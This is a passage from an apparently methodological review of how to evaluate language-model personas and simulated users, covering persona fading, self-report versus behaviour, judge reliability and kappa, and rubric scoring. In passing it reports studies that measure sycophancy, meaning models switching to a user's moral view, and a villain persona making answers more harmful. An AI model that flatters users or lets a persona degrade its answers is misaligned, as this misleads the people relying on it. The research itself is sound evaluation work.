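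Each model then talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner, which asked simple follow-up questions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model completed an ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three model judges that had not seen the persona used the observer version of the questionnaire to rate the conversation so far. Both scores run from 0 to 36.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
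|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

For the high persona, the observers' score fell by 3.5 points, or about one standard deviation, while the self-report hardly changed. The fall ranged from 1.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 5.5 for GPT-5.1.

Five psychologists checked the model judges by rating 20 texts on the same scale. Their average ratings agreed closely with the models', with an intraclass correlation of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement). But the 95% interval ran from 0.57 to 0.99, and the texts were single accounts of a workday, not long conversations. The model judges agreed less with one another as the conversations went on, so their scores are least certain at the turns where the personas seemed to fade.

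The last row of the table shows a different weakness of self-reports. Models with no persona rated themselves at 14.9, close to the moderate persona's 16.8, perhaps because a model with no information to base its answers on picks middling ones. Removing the moderate persona lowers the self-report at turn 6 by only 1.9 points, but lowers the observers' score by 11.8. A researcher who relied on the questionnaire would wrongly conclude that the persona had almost no effect.

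The persona may still have influenced the model despite the fading. The conversation may have moved to topics where symptoms don't show, and the judges may have scored longer texts differently. The questionnaire, by contrast, asks about symptoms directly every time, with the persona still in the prompt.

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, helps to separate these explanations. Five models played students for nine turns, and the judges scored only the latest three turns each time. In open conversation about a school day, the judges' score for the high persona still fell by 4.0 points, so the growing length of the text can't fully explain the drop. With fixed prompts about lectures, group work and homework, the score fell by 0.1. The self-reports stayed nearly constant in both versions.

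The open conversations probably offered fewer occasions to show the symptoms. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the fixed prompts may also have drawn out symptoms that would not have appeared in a natural conversation. If the nurse at the bus hearing stops mentioning her shift after a long discussion of parking, the researcher should ask how she gets home at five in the morning before concluding that the persona has worn off.

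### Describing a trait and acting on it

Even the observers' scores rest on what the model wrote about itself. A persona can mention missing a deadline without having missed one. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behavior in tasks. In one task, a model answered a moral dilemma and then received it again with a user's conflicting opinion. The paper measured sycophancy by how often the model switched to the user's view.

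Prompting models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-rated agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95) but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy (0.03). This is limited evidence that the models ignored the persona, because an agreeable person can hold firm on a moral question. But the models' self-ratings also predicted their behaviour poorly under default prompts. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some larger models did better. Across all the links, significant or not, Qwen3-235B matched the human direction 82% of the time, so self-ratings may predict behaviour better in today's best models.

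Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, used each model's own answers to predict how it would behave in conversation:

1. They created agents with different ages, regions and levels of education, and gave some of them a leaning on the topic.
2. Each agent rated a statement, such as one in favour of taxes or one preferring Coca-Cola to Pepsi, from 1 to 5. It also answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people change its mind.
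3. Pairs of agents discussed the topic.
4. A model judge scored how far they agreed at the end, from 1 for complete disagreement to 5 for complete agreement.

In all seven open-weight models tested, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, agents agreed less when their ratings were further apart and more when they had described themselves as open to persuasion. The self-reports therefore predicted the direction of the effects.

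The agents' ratings poorly predicted how much they would agree. In the detailed results, which are from Qwen2.5-7B, agents with opposite ratings of 1 and 5 still averaged about 3.6 for agreement, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. Greater openness also mostly failed to increase agreement between agents with opposite ratings, where it should have mattered most. Only 6 of 28 combinations of openness scores led to more agreement than pairing two agents who had both described themselves as stubborn.

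Mooney and colleagues estimate that agents with opposite ratings should have scored 1.8, assuming that opposed agents should disagree as strongly as like-minded ones agree. That assumption is doubtful because people are often polite to strangers, and they had no human conversations for comparison. The judge was also a small model and may have confused agreement between the agents with agreement with the statement. That would explain why two agents who both disliked something scored lower than two who both liked it.

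Still, a score that almost never drops below the midpoint is hard to explain by politeness alone. If the nurse rates early buses at 5 and the resident beside the depot rates them at 1, they may well spend the hearing agreeing that everyone deserves a good service. Their ratings would then poorly predict what a simulated meeting would decide.

### Asking the model to step out of character

In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of 30 tests of how a persona affects a model. One prompt begins, "Please step out of any character you may have been playing", and then asks the model who it really is. If the model still answers as Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, the persona has persisted.

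This result counts towards *robustness*, one of five components of the Persona-Adoption Depth score. A separate score, Value Drift, mostly measures whether the persona makes the model's answers more harmful. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

A model can score high on depth and low on drift. When the system prompt told GPT-4.1 to be Voldemort and to answer every question in character, the model scored 0.99 for depth and 0.64 for drift. When the prompt said only "You are Lord Voldemort", depth fell slightly, to 0.85, while drift fell to 0.18. The model still claimed to be Voldemort but gave far fewer of the answers he would give.

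The step-out question measures how well a persona persists when the model is asked to drop it, not whether the persona affects the model's other outputs. A model that argues and votes as the nurse, then says it is a language model when asked to step out, has followed both instructions, which is the better result for most simulations. A model that insists on being the nurse has ignored the latest instruction, and may or may not vote as she would.

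The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones, several of their early findings no longer held. In one group of setups, where a tag in the prompt switched the persona on, the rate at which models acknowledged playing a role fell from 95% to 45%. A researcher who relies on self-reports should try several neutral wordings and check that they give similar results.

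### Where a source report comes from

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how a model produces its reply when asked for the source of its answer. They gave four open-weight models a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. When the document gave Tokyo as the capital of France, the models typically answered "Tokyo" and named the document as the source. When the document was about the capital of Canada, they answered "Paris" and named their own knowledge.

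A model could produce these reports by rereading the document, by checking whether the answer fits its existing knowledge, or by using information left over from answering. To find out which, the researchers edited the model's *key-value cache*.

As a model processes text, it stores a set of numbers for each word or part of a word. It reuses these numbers when processing later words, so it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. The numbers for a word also depend on the text before it, so those stored for "What is the capital of France?" differ depending on whether the question follows a document about Paris or one about snow.

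The researchers made their edits after the model had answered and before they asked about the source, so the edits could affect only the model's report. Swapping documents before the model answers can change the answer itself.

In one experiment, researchers deleted a document's stored state or replaced it with another document's, leaving the stored state of the question and answer unchanged. None of the four models ever changed its report of where its answer came from, even though the models could quote the replacement document. After a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that gave Paris as the capital didn't change its report either.

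In another experiment, they took two runs that had both produced the answer "Paris", one with a document that said so and one with an irrelevant document. They copied the stored state of the question and answer from one run into the other. In every case they analysed, the model's report then switched to match the run the state had come from. The document and the words of the answer had stayed the same, so rereading the document or judging the answer can't fully explain the report, which depended on a trace left by the process of answering. When they used paragraphs from Wikipedia instead of single sentences, the report matched the run the state had come from in at least 97% of cases.

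The trace also seems connected to which source the model uses. In the two smaller models, the researchers found a pattern in the stored state that separated runs with a supporting document from runs with an irrelevant one. Strengthening or weakening this pattern while the model answered switched the answer between the document's version and the remembered one in 51% to 85% of cases, even though the instructions favoured the other source.

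These results do not show that source reports are generally accurate, and Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that they are. They kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report, so their perfect rates describe what controls a report, not how often reports are right. They also used only one wording of the source question, and they could not tell whether the trace records that the document contained the answer or that the model used it.

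That last uncertainty matters for responsiveness. When the document said that the capital was Paris, the model was expected to report that its answer came from the document. But the researchers had chosen facts that each model could already recall, so it would have answered "Paris" without the document. The report is defensible, but even an honest and accurate source report can fail to show whether removing the document would change the answer, which is what an ablation tests.

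### When to ask and when to test

A recall question is most useful for detecting a brief that never reached the model. Suppose a software error drops the transit notice from 40% of prompts. If the notice raises opposition to the new timetable by 30 percentage points when present, the average rise will be only 18 points, and the model will seem to respond weakly. Recall questions would show that many runs lacked the notice, and the researcher could then fix the error and rerun the test. Checking the saved prompts, where possible, is more direct, but it doesn't show whether a hosted service shortened them or whether the model could find the notice in a long document.

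The question should ask for a detail that the model can't guess, such as the name of the stop, Tellwick Rise. The detail should also be absent from the speech. When Afendulev and colleagues deleted a document's stored state and asked Qwen3-32B to repeat the document, it still did so in 26% of cases, apparently by working backwards from its own answer. If the nurse's speech already mentions the 5:07, the researcher should ask for the last date for booking the shuttle.

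A model's self-description can reveal that it misread its persona, as when a model assigned the persona of a night-shift nurse says she works days, but a correct self-description doesn't show that the persona affects any other output. In a simulated survey, the self-description may be the result the researcher wants, in which case it needs the same swap and shuffle tests as any other output.

Researchers should test what a persona would buy, argue or vote for before making claims about it, and should test a supposed reason for that behaviour by changing it. Suppose a model playing a nurse votes to restore the early bus and says it's because her shift ends at five. The researcher should change the persona so that her shift ends at six and see whether the model still votes the same way.

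## How reliably people and models judge whether a persona was followed

A program can count votes or check which bus a speech names, but a person or another language model has to read the nurse's speech to judge whether it fits her persona. Some researchers use a *built-in rubric*, a set of scoring criteria that they fix before the scored runs. Others use *post-hoc coding*, which means labelling the transcripts afterwards. Both methods often depend on a judge, so the judge needs testing too. The test should cover *reliability*, the degree to which repeated or independent measurements agree, and *validity*, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture.

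### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test reliability by having two judges score the same outputs independently. For example, two coders might each read 200 turns from simulated hearings and mark the turns that break the persona. *Percent agreement* is the share of outputs that both judges label the same way.

| | B marks a break | B passes the turn |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks a break** | 10 | 10 |
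| **A passes the turn** | 10 | 170 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 turns, or 90%. But each coder marks only 10% of turns, so they would agree on most of them even if they marked turns at random. Both would mark the same turn 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which makes chance agreement 82%. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining 18 points that the coders achieved:

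κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

When persona breaks are rare, percent agreement and kappa can each mislead on their own. A coder who marked no breaks would still agree with coder A on 180 turns, or 90% of them. Kappa would be 0 for this coder, but it depends on how common the breaks are as well as on how good the coders are. Suppose that two coders each catch 90% of real breaks and wrongly mark 5% of good turns, with independent errors. If half of the turns are breaks, they agree 86% of the time and kappa is 0.72. If only 5% are breaks, agreement rises to 90% and kappa falls to 0.41, although the coders' error rates are the same. Publishing the whole table of counts is safer. For the 200 turns, the table shows that each coder confirmed only half of the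 breaks that the other marked.

For graded scores, researchers often use *rank agreement*, which compares the order in which two judges place the outputs. Kendall's tau is the share of output pairs that the judges put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Spearman's correlation is the correlation between the two judges' ranks. Neither measure depends on the level of the scores. If one judge gives every speech a point more than the other does, their rank agreement is perfect, but they will disagree about how many speeches deserve at least a 4.

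### Whether a judge must be able to name the speaker

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, argue that a judge who can't tell which character is speaking can't credibly assess how well a model plays that character. They gave models two turns of dialogue from a novel, screenplay or educational video, told them who spoke first, and asked them to pick the second speaker from four or five candidates with detailed profiles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people.

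The two figures come from different sets of questions. The models answered about 28,600 questions, which the researchers had kept because another model, Qwen-max, put no more than 50% confidence in the right answer. Twenty students each answered 50 questions that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence. This selection may have helped the students, although Zhou and colleagues regard it as a handicap. A good model should be unsure when a dialogue contains too little information to identify the speaker, so choosing confident errors may have removed many of the questions that nobody could answer.

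Most persona judging doesn't require identifying the speaker, because the judge normally knows whom the model was supposed to play. If the nurse mentions where she parked her car, a judge can mark a break from the persona even if it couldn't tell her from four similar nurses. Several models also ranked the right character first or second almost every time. Identifying the speaker matters more in long meeting transcripts, where a judge who attributes the nurse's words to the resident beside the depot will score both wrongly.

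The models in *PersonaEval* date from mid-2025 or earlier. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on a task closer to the real one, scoring how well a reply fits a given persona. The study took replies written for a personality trait, such as high agreeableness, and created mismatches by changing the trait or the reply. GPT-5.4 scored a randomly chosen matching reply above a randomly chosen mismatched one 99% of the time when the mismatch involved the opposite trait, but only 78% of the time when it involved a different trait, such as extraversion in place of agreeableness. Some of these harder cases may not be true mismatches, since an outgoing reply can also be agreeable. Still, a judge that easily tells a kind nurse from a hostile one may miss subtler departures from the persona.

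### Spotting a reply that ignores the brief

A judge of responsiveness has to notice when a reply leaves out information it should have used. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PersEvalBench*, tested this with 403 scenarios in which an assistant has talked to the user before. In one, a user who wanted only online options later prefers a mix of online and in-person ones. The assistant's next reply may follow the new preference, ignore it or stick to the old one. The judge has to decide whether the reply uses the user's information properly, too little or too much.

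In a sample with 36 replies that used too little information, two human annotators each caught 94.4%. The best model with published results, Kimi K2.5, caught 63.9%. Over the whole benchmark, five model judges often detected a problem but misidentified it, classifying 26.6% of the replies that used too little information as using too much. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly, so finding the information wasn't the main difficulty.

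The human annotators caught only 56% of the replies that used too much, compared with 70% for Kimi. But Kimi also wrongly rejected 26% of the good replies, while the annotators rejected only 5.5%. A detection rate means little without this false-positive rate. Under Liu and colleagues' scoring, a judge that always answered "too much" would catch 67.7% of all errors, more than any model with published results, but it would also reject every good reply.

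When the models saw a good and a bad reply side by side, they picked the good one in 89% of pairs. When they scored each reply separately, the good one scored higher in only 63% of pairs, and nearly all the others were ties. For the bus hearing, a researcher could likewise show the judge one speech written with the transit notice and one written without it, and ask which speaker had read the notice. The answer would show which speech used the notice more, but not whether either used it well enough.

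### How well judges agree in practice

Agreement between human and model judges can vary widely within a single study. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds, and found that the models played them less faithfully as the conversations went on. Atla Selene Mini, a small model trained for evaluation, was the judge for most measures. One of the researchers checked its judgments by rating 50 items of each kind.

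| What the judge decided | Exact agreement | Further measure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply refused a request | 98% | κ = 0.96 |
| Which of two replies better answered a question put to the character | 72% | κ = 0.44 |
| Which of two replies better followed a general instruction | 58% | κ = 0.12 |
| How well a reply fitted the character, from 1 to 5 | 64% | 94% within one point |
| How strongly a reply showed a personality trait, from 1 to 5 | 62% | 88% within one point |

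The overall kappa of 0.65 is a poor guide to agreement in any of these rows. On general instructions, the judge agreed with the human barely more often than chance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute this to pairs of replies that were equally good or equally bad. That is plausible, but it also means that many of the judge's choices on general instructions were close to arbitrary.

The conclusion that personas fade rests partly on ratings of how well replies fitted the character, for which the study gives no kappa. Raters can easily come within one point of each other on a five-point scale. Two raters picking at random would do so 52% of the time, and two who used only 4 and 5 would always do so. The decline may well be real, since random errors average out over many replies and a constant bias affects early and late replies alike. But it would be in doubt if the judge got harsher as conversations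 grew longer, and 50 ratings by one person can't rule that out. The same judge did poorly on Li and colleagues' harder mismatches, scoring the match above the mismatch only 63% of the time.

Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *RoleFUZZER*, also measured how often people agree with one another. They gave models roles such as tutor, job interviewer and game villain. Each role had four principles, such as a tutor not handing over a complete solution, and simulated users tested whether the models kept to them. GPT-5-mini rated every reply on every principle as full adherence, partial deviation or clear breach, and four annotators did the same for a sample of 80 conversations. GPT-5-mini agreed with a person 76.1% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 77.0% of the time. For clear breaches, the figures were 90.7% and 91.0%.

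Ghate and colleagues report percent agreement instead of kappa because most ratings were full adherence, but percent agreement is least informative when one rating is so common. In the example with 200 turns, the sleeping coder agrees with each of the other two 90% of the time, as often as those two agree with each other. Matching the human agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a judge can find breaches.

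Better evidence comes from a role in which the model worked as an agent in a customer database, because a program could detect many breaches from the saved records. GPT-5-mini, acting as the judge, agreed with the program on three of the four principles, with a kappa between 0.86 and 0.89. Kappa was only 0.14 on the fourth, but there the judge mostly marked steps that the agent had skipped, which the records couldn't show.

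In 13 cases, the judge marked a clear breach where the annotators agreed there was none. In 10 of these, the model had breached the same principle earlier in the conversation, and the judge attributed that breach to a later reply. This error inflates a count of breaches per reply, but not a count of conversations with at least one breach. The averages also hide a difference between personas. The judge and the annotators agreed only 60.5% of the time on whether the job interviewer had deviated at all, compared with 83.0% for the tutor.

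Model judges do better on narrow questions. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 single-criterion, yes-or-no checks on research reports and transcripts of coding agents. Two groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of them, almost the same as in the example with 200 turns. Kappa was higher, at 0.81 instead of 0.44, because chance agreement was only about 50%.

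Each judge's score is its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of satisfied criteria it recognises as satisfied and the share of unsatisfied criteria it recognises as unsatisfied. A judge that always says yes gets 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7% on the reports, compared with 94.5% for people, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on the coding transcripts, compared with 90.5% for people. The best model judges were about as good as trained annotators, even on very long transcripts. On the transcripts, every model tested did worse when a prompt contained four or five criteria instead of one, often by ten points or more.

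Persona judgements are rarely that clear-cut. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. They would have kept a criterion such as "the speaker names the 5:07 bus", but probably not "the speaker sounds like someone coming off a night shift".

### Scoring sentence by sentence

A single score for a whole speech can average out opposite errors. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, therefore had GPT-4o rate each sentence from 1 to 5 on the assigned trait, such as extraversion, and left out sentences that revealed nothing about it. They calculate three "atomic" measures from these ratings:

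- *Atomic accuracy* is the share of sentences whose rating falls in the range for the persona. For a persona in the middle of the scale, the range is 2.33 to 3.67.
- *Internal consistency* is 1 − 2 × SD / (max − min), where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings within one reply, and max and min are the ends of the scale.
- *Retest consistency* compares several replies to the same prompt. It uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of shifting that would turn one reply's distribution of ratings into another's.

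Suppose the persona is neither extroverted nor introverted. One speech has four sentences rated 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another has four rated 5, 1, 5 and 1. Both average 3, so a whole-response score could treat them as equally good. The first speech has an atomic accuracy of 1 and an internal consistency of 1. The second has an accuracy of 0, and its standard deviation is 2, so its consistency is 1 − 2 × 2/4 = 0. When GPT-4o wrote essays as this persona, the average rating was 2.69, which is inside the middle range, but only 40% of the sentences were rated in that range.

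It is debatable whether the second kind of text is out of character. In an example from Shin and colleagues, the writer enjoys coffee with friends but finds it draining, and loves a brainstorming session but then suddenly wants to be alone. Many readers would consider this a good portrayal of someone between the two extremes, yet its atomic accuracy is 0. Judging sentences in isolation also removes context that can change their meaning, as when "I love waiting in the cold" follows a sentence about a cancelled bus.

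Only atomic accuracy depends on the assigned persona, so a model could ignore its persona and still score perfectly on the two consistency measures.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, six people compared 250 pairs of sentences and decided which sentence in each pair showed more of the trait. They agreed well with one another, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) ranging from 0.74 to 0.96 depending on the trait. Kendall's tau between their judgements and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.67 to 0.76, which means the people and the model ordered roughly 84% to 88% of the pairs the same way, if there were no ties. This supports the order of GPT-4o's ratings but not the cutoffs, which matter because atomic accuracy depends on which side of a cutoff a sentence falls.

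Even sentence scores can hide a serious break if the researcher averages them. If the nurse isn't supposed to have a car but mentions her car in one sentence out of ten, she still scores 90%. Ghate and colleagues avoid this by classifying each conversation by its worst reply, but false alarms then accumulate. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of replies would wrongly flag about 15% of conversations with eight replies, if its errors are independent. Researchers who know the judge's error rates can partly correct for this.

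### Mistakes that judges share

Adding more judges helps if they make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of three strong models and found that they overlapped by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the coding transcripts, so combining those judges could remove many errors. Asking the same judge several times also helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, and repetition can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

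A panel can also miss mistakes that its judges share. *PersonaArena* (2026) uses three model judges and calls in a fourth only when their scores differ by more than a set amount, so an error that all three make is not re-examined. In *RoleFUZZER*, GPT-5-mini agreed with GPT-5 on 86% of overall judgements and with people on 76.1%. The two figures come from different samples, but they are consistent with related models sharing some mistakes. The risk is greater if the same model also wrote the criteria.

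Stereotypes are a likely source of such mistakes. In one question from *PersonaEval*, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and someone replies that he is getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy. The speaker is Ron, but a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave him only a 10% chance, because the reply's measured tone didn't suit him, and gave Hermione 75%, because the reply was cautious and logical. Harry's thought about Ron is a less decisive clue than Zhou and colleagues suggest, since he could be thinking about Ron while talking to Hermione. But a judge that relies on stereotypes like these would mark Ron down for staying calm. At the bus hearing, it might rate a nurse who talks about her devotion to her patients above one who complains drily about the depot's budget, although real nurses do both.

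*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) found that model judges preferred replies written from a prompt that named the character to replies written from an anonymised version of the prompt. The researchers suspect that models learned about the named characters in training, so a high score may depend less on the brief than it appears to. The result doesn't show whether the named replies were better or only closer to what the judge had learned about the character.

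Checking a model judge against people doesn't solve this, because people have stereotypes too. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 models with human judges on 20 datasets, and they warn that models and people may agree because their biases are similar. On graded scores, the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that this is because models and non-experts both rely on surface features. The models are old, but the concern about similar biases still applies. For the bus hearing, it would be worth including a few people who have worked night shifts among the judges.

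Judges can also agree perfectly that an output fits a persona even if the model ignored that persona. Ten people would probably all say that "Public transport matters to our community" fits the nurse, but a model could plausibly write that sentence without being given her persona.

To test whether a judge's scores reflect responsiveness to the persona, the researcher can mix the nurse's speeches with speeches from runs that used no persona or the depot resident's, and ask the judge to score all of them as the nurse's. If the nurse's own speeches score no higher, either the persona had no effect or the judge can't detect it. Adding speeches that deliberately break the persona, such as one in which the nurse drives home after her shift, helps distinguish these explanations. If the judge misses these breaks, it is probably missing subtler ones too.

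## Rubrics built into the environment

Anyone judging the nurse's speech has to decide what counts as following the brief. With a built-in rubric, the researcher decides this before the scored runs. The rubric may rely on facts a program can look up, pass-or-fail criteria written for that brief, or a judge's general impression.

In a *mechanical check*, a program inspects the results of a run, such as an order, a file or a vote. In AgentPersonaBench, 78.5% of the checks work this way. When the vegan persona orders from a mock restaurant website, a program reads the final cart and the submitted order. One programmer persona writes no comments, indents by two spaces and avoids error handling, so Huang and colleagues use a program to look for each of these habits in the submitted code. What the model writes about its diet or habits doesn't affect either check.

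Conversations rarely leave such a clear record, so the researcher can write *pass-or-fail criteria* from each brief, such as "the customer gives her phone number only when asked", and have a judge apply them to the transcript. With *general ratings*, the judge instead scores every character on the same scales.

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated social world, is an early example of general ratings. Models played 40 characters in 90 scenarios, such as two friends on a freezing camping trip with one blanket. Each character had a private goal. GPT-4 and human annotators rated each performance on seven dimensions. The last two columns show how closely GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ratings, depending on who played the character.

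| Dimension | Range | Played by a model | Played by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | – |
| Relationships | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Following social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

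Believability comes closest to measuring whether the model followed its persona. It covers both whether the character behaves naturally and whether its actions fit its traits. Plausible default behavior can score well on both, because it reads naturally and contradicts nothing in the profile.

The believability scores also did little to separate good performances from mediocre ones. GPT-4 rated its own performances 9.28 on average and GPT-3.5's 9.15. On 20 especially hard tasks, it rated itself 9.25 when it talked to people, and rated people 9.10 when they talked to one another. Yet GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn on these tasks while people used 16.8, and a score for natural behaviour should probably reflect that difference.

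Zhou and colleagues write in their conference slides that GPT-4 agreed with people 74% of the time when it rated models, but in the paper they make the weaker claim that 74% of GPT-4's scores were within a standard deviation of people's. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.50), and when GPT-4 disagreed with them, it more often scored too high than too low.

### Four criteria for the bus hearing

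Suppose the nurse speaks at the hearing and then votes on a proposal to restore the cancelled early run by cutting an afternoon one. The researcher writes four criteria and applies them to two sets of outputs. The model had the full brief for one set and only the topic and the proposal for the other. The percentages are invented.

| Criterion | Checked by | Pass without the brief | Pass with the brief |
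|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to restore the early run | Vote record | 50% | 90% |
| Names the 5:07 bus | Text search | 2% | 85% |
| Says she needs the bus to get home from her shift | Judge | 3% | 80% |
| Never suggests that she has a car | Judge | 98% | 99% |

The statement "Public transport matters to our community" passes the criterion about the car, and a yes vote may well follow it. If the rubric contained only the vote and car criteria, about half of the runs without a brief would get full marks.

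The vote is still worth scoring because it is the outcome of the hearing, but the evidence of responsiveness is the rise from 50% to 90%, not the 90% alone. The criterion about the car can catch a serious error, but passing it is almost no evidence of responsiveness. A plausible default response would rarely name the 5:07 or mention the nurse's shift, but a model could pass both criteria just by copying details from the brief.

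### Scoring simulated customers

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) applies pass-or-fail criteria to user simulators in customer-service tests from the tau-bench family, which cover phones, flights, shop orders and bank accounts. The usual score, the *task reward*, records only whether the agent succeeded. But the simulator also has a private brief, which sets out who the customer is, what they know and don't know, and what they want. It is also given general guidelines, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving information.

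Jain and Sandhu turned these instructions into a rubric and applied it as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 read each brief, the guidelines, the actions open to the customer and one sample conversation. It then wrote four to eight criteria per task. Each one had to quote the passage that supports it, concern only the customer, and be something that a transcript could show to be false.
2. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed each set of criteria. Among other things, it checked whether the instructions supported them, whether a simulator could meet them, and whether any were redundant. The final rubric has 2,141 criteria, or about 5.7 per task.
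3. Seven simulators each played the customer once in 375 tasks. GPT-5.5 was the agent every time.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the conversations one criterion at a time, without knowing which simulator had played the customer.

The criteria cover four kinds of failure: inventing facts or actions, disclosing information too early, straying from the goal, and withholding information or skipping actions that the agent requested.

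A simulator passes an episode only if it meets every criterion that applies. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the simulator meets criterion *j* in episode *i*, and 0 if it doesn't. With *m* criteria, the episode's score is:

*f*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ₁ × *c*ᵢ₂ × … × *c*ᵢₘ

A single zero makes the whole product zero. The *User Fidelity Score* (UFS) is the average over all *N* episodes:

UFS = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ

The table gives averages over the four kinds of customer service.

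| Simulator | User Fidelity Score | Agent's success rate | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 79.6% | 5.6 cents |
| Gemma 31B | 84.5% | 73.7% | 1.8 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 78.4% | 18.4 cents |
| Gemma 26B | 75.9% | 72.0% | 1.5 cents |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 72.0% | 0.6 cents |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 61.2% | 77.9% | 2.5 cents |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59.9% | 64.4% | 1.4 cents |

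The same agent's success rate varied by 15.2 percentage points depending on who played the customer. The agent's success is also weak evidence that the simulator followed its criteria, since the simulator violated at least one in 24.4% of successful episodes.

The most common failure was premature disclosure, with 480 cases. In one, a customer calling phone support gives a name and number before the agent has asked for either. Jain and Sandhu compared episodes with and without this failure for each simulator and type of service. The agent's success rate was only 4.3 points lower on average when the customer disclosed too early, and in the median comparison it was slightly higher. Straying from the goal was rarer, with 134 cases, but was associated with a success rate 51.5 points lower.

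Premature disclosure may still change what the benchmark measures. Among successful episodes, the agent used its tools 1.06 fewer times and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer disclosed too much. On a benchmark meant to test how well an agent gathers information, the agent would get full credit for gathering less of it. Jain and Sandhu attribute the difference to the disclosure, but they didn't assign disclosure at random, and some of the difference may arise because simulators disclose more on tasks that need fewer steps anyway.

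A simulator that gives its phone number too early has used its brief but hasn't followed the instruction about timing, and real customers might also give theirs early. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found that on average people's first message to a chatbot covered 56% of what they wanted, compared with 70% to 77% for ordinary assistant models told to play users. Chatbot conversations differ from customer service, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with Jain and Sandhu's caution that their score measures whether a simulator follows its instructions, not whether it resembles a person.

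### How strict an all-pass score is

If a simulator meets each of six criteria 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it passes only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of episodes. On the same assumption, with 5.7 criteria per task, the highest and lowest scores in the table correspond to meeting each criterion about 97% and 91% of the time. The simulators therefore differ less on each criterion than in their overall scores.

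Real failures are rarely independent. A simulator that meets each of six criteria in 95% of episodes would pass 70% of episodes if the failures never occurred together, and 95% if they always did. All-pass scores also aren't comparable between tasks with rubrics of different lengths. With independent failures and the same 95% rate per criterion, a task with four criteria gives a score of 81% and a task with eight gives 66%. Grading errors also accumulate, as they do when a judge classifies a conversation by its worst reply.

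Requiring an output to pass every check is often appropriate, since one invented account number can ruin a test. But partial scores add useful information. Huang and colleagues report both kinds of score for 1,172 tasks that each test several traits. GPT-6 Sol led GPT-6 Luna by 23.9 points in tasks passed completely, but by 16.9 points in the average share of checks passed. They also warn that a low rate of complete passes doesn't show that traits interfere with one another, because passing several checks is harder than passing one even when the checks are independent.

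An all-pass score also doesn't show which criteria a simulator fails. When Jain and Sandhu left out the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third, and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last. Someone who needs simulated customers that don't invent facts should look at the disclosure criteria separately.

### Why fix the criteria in advance

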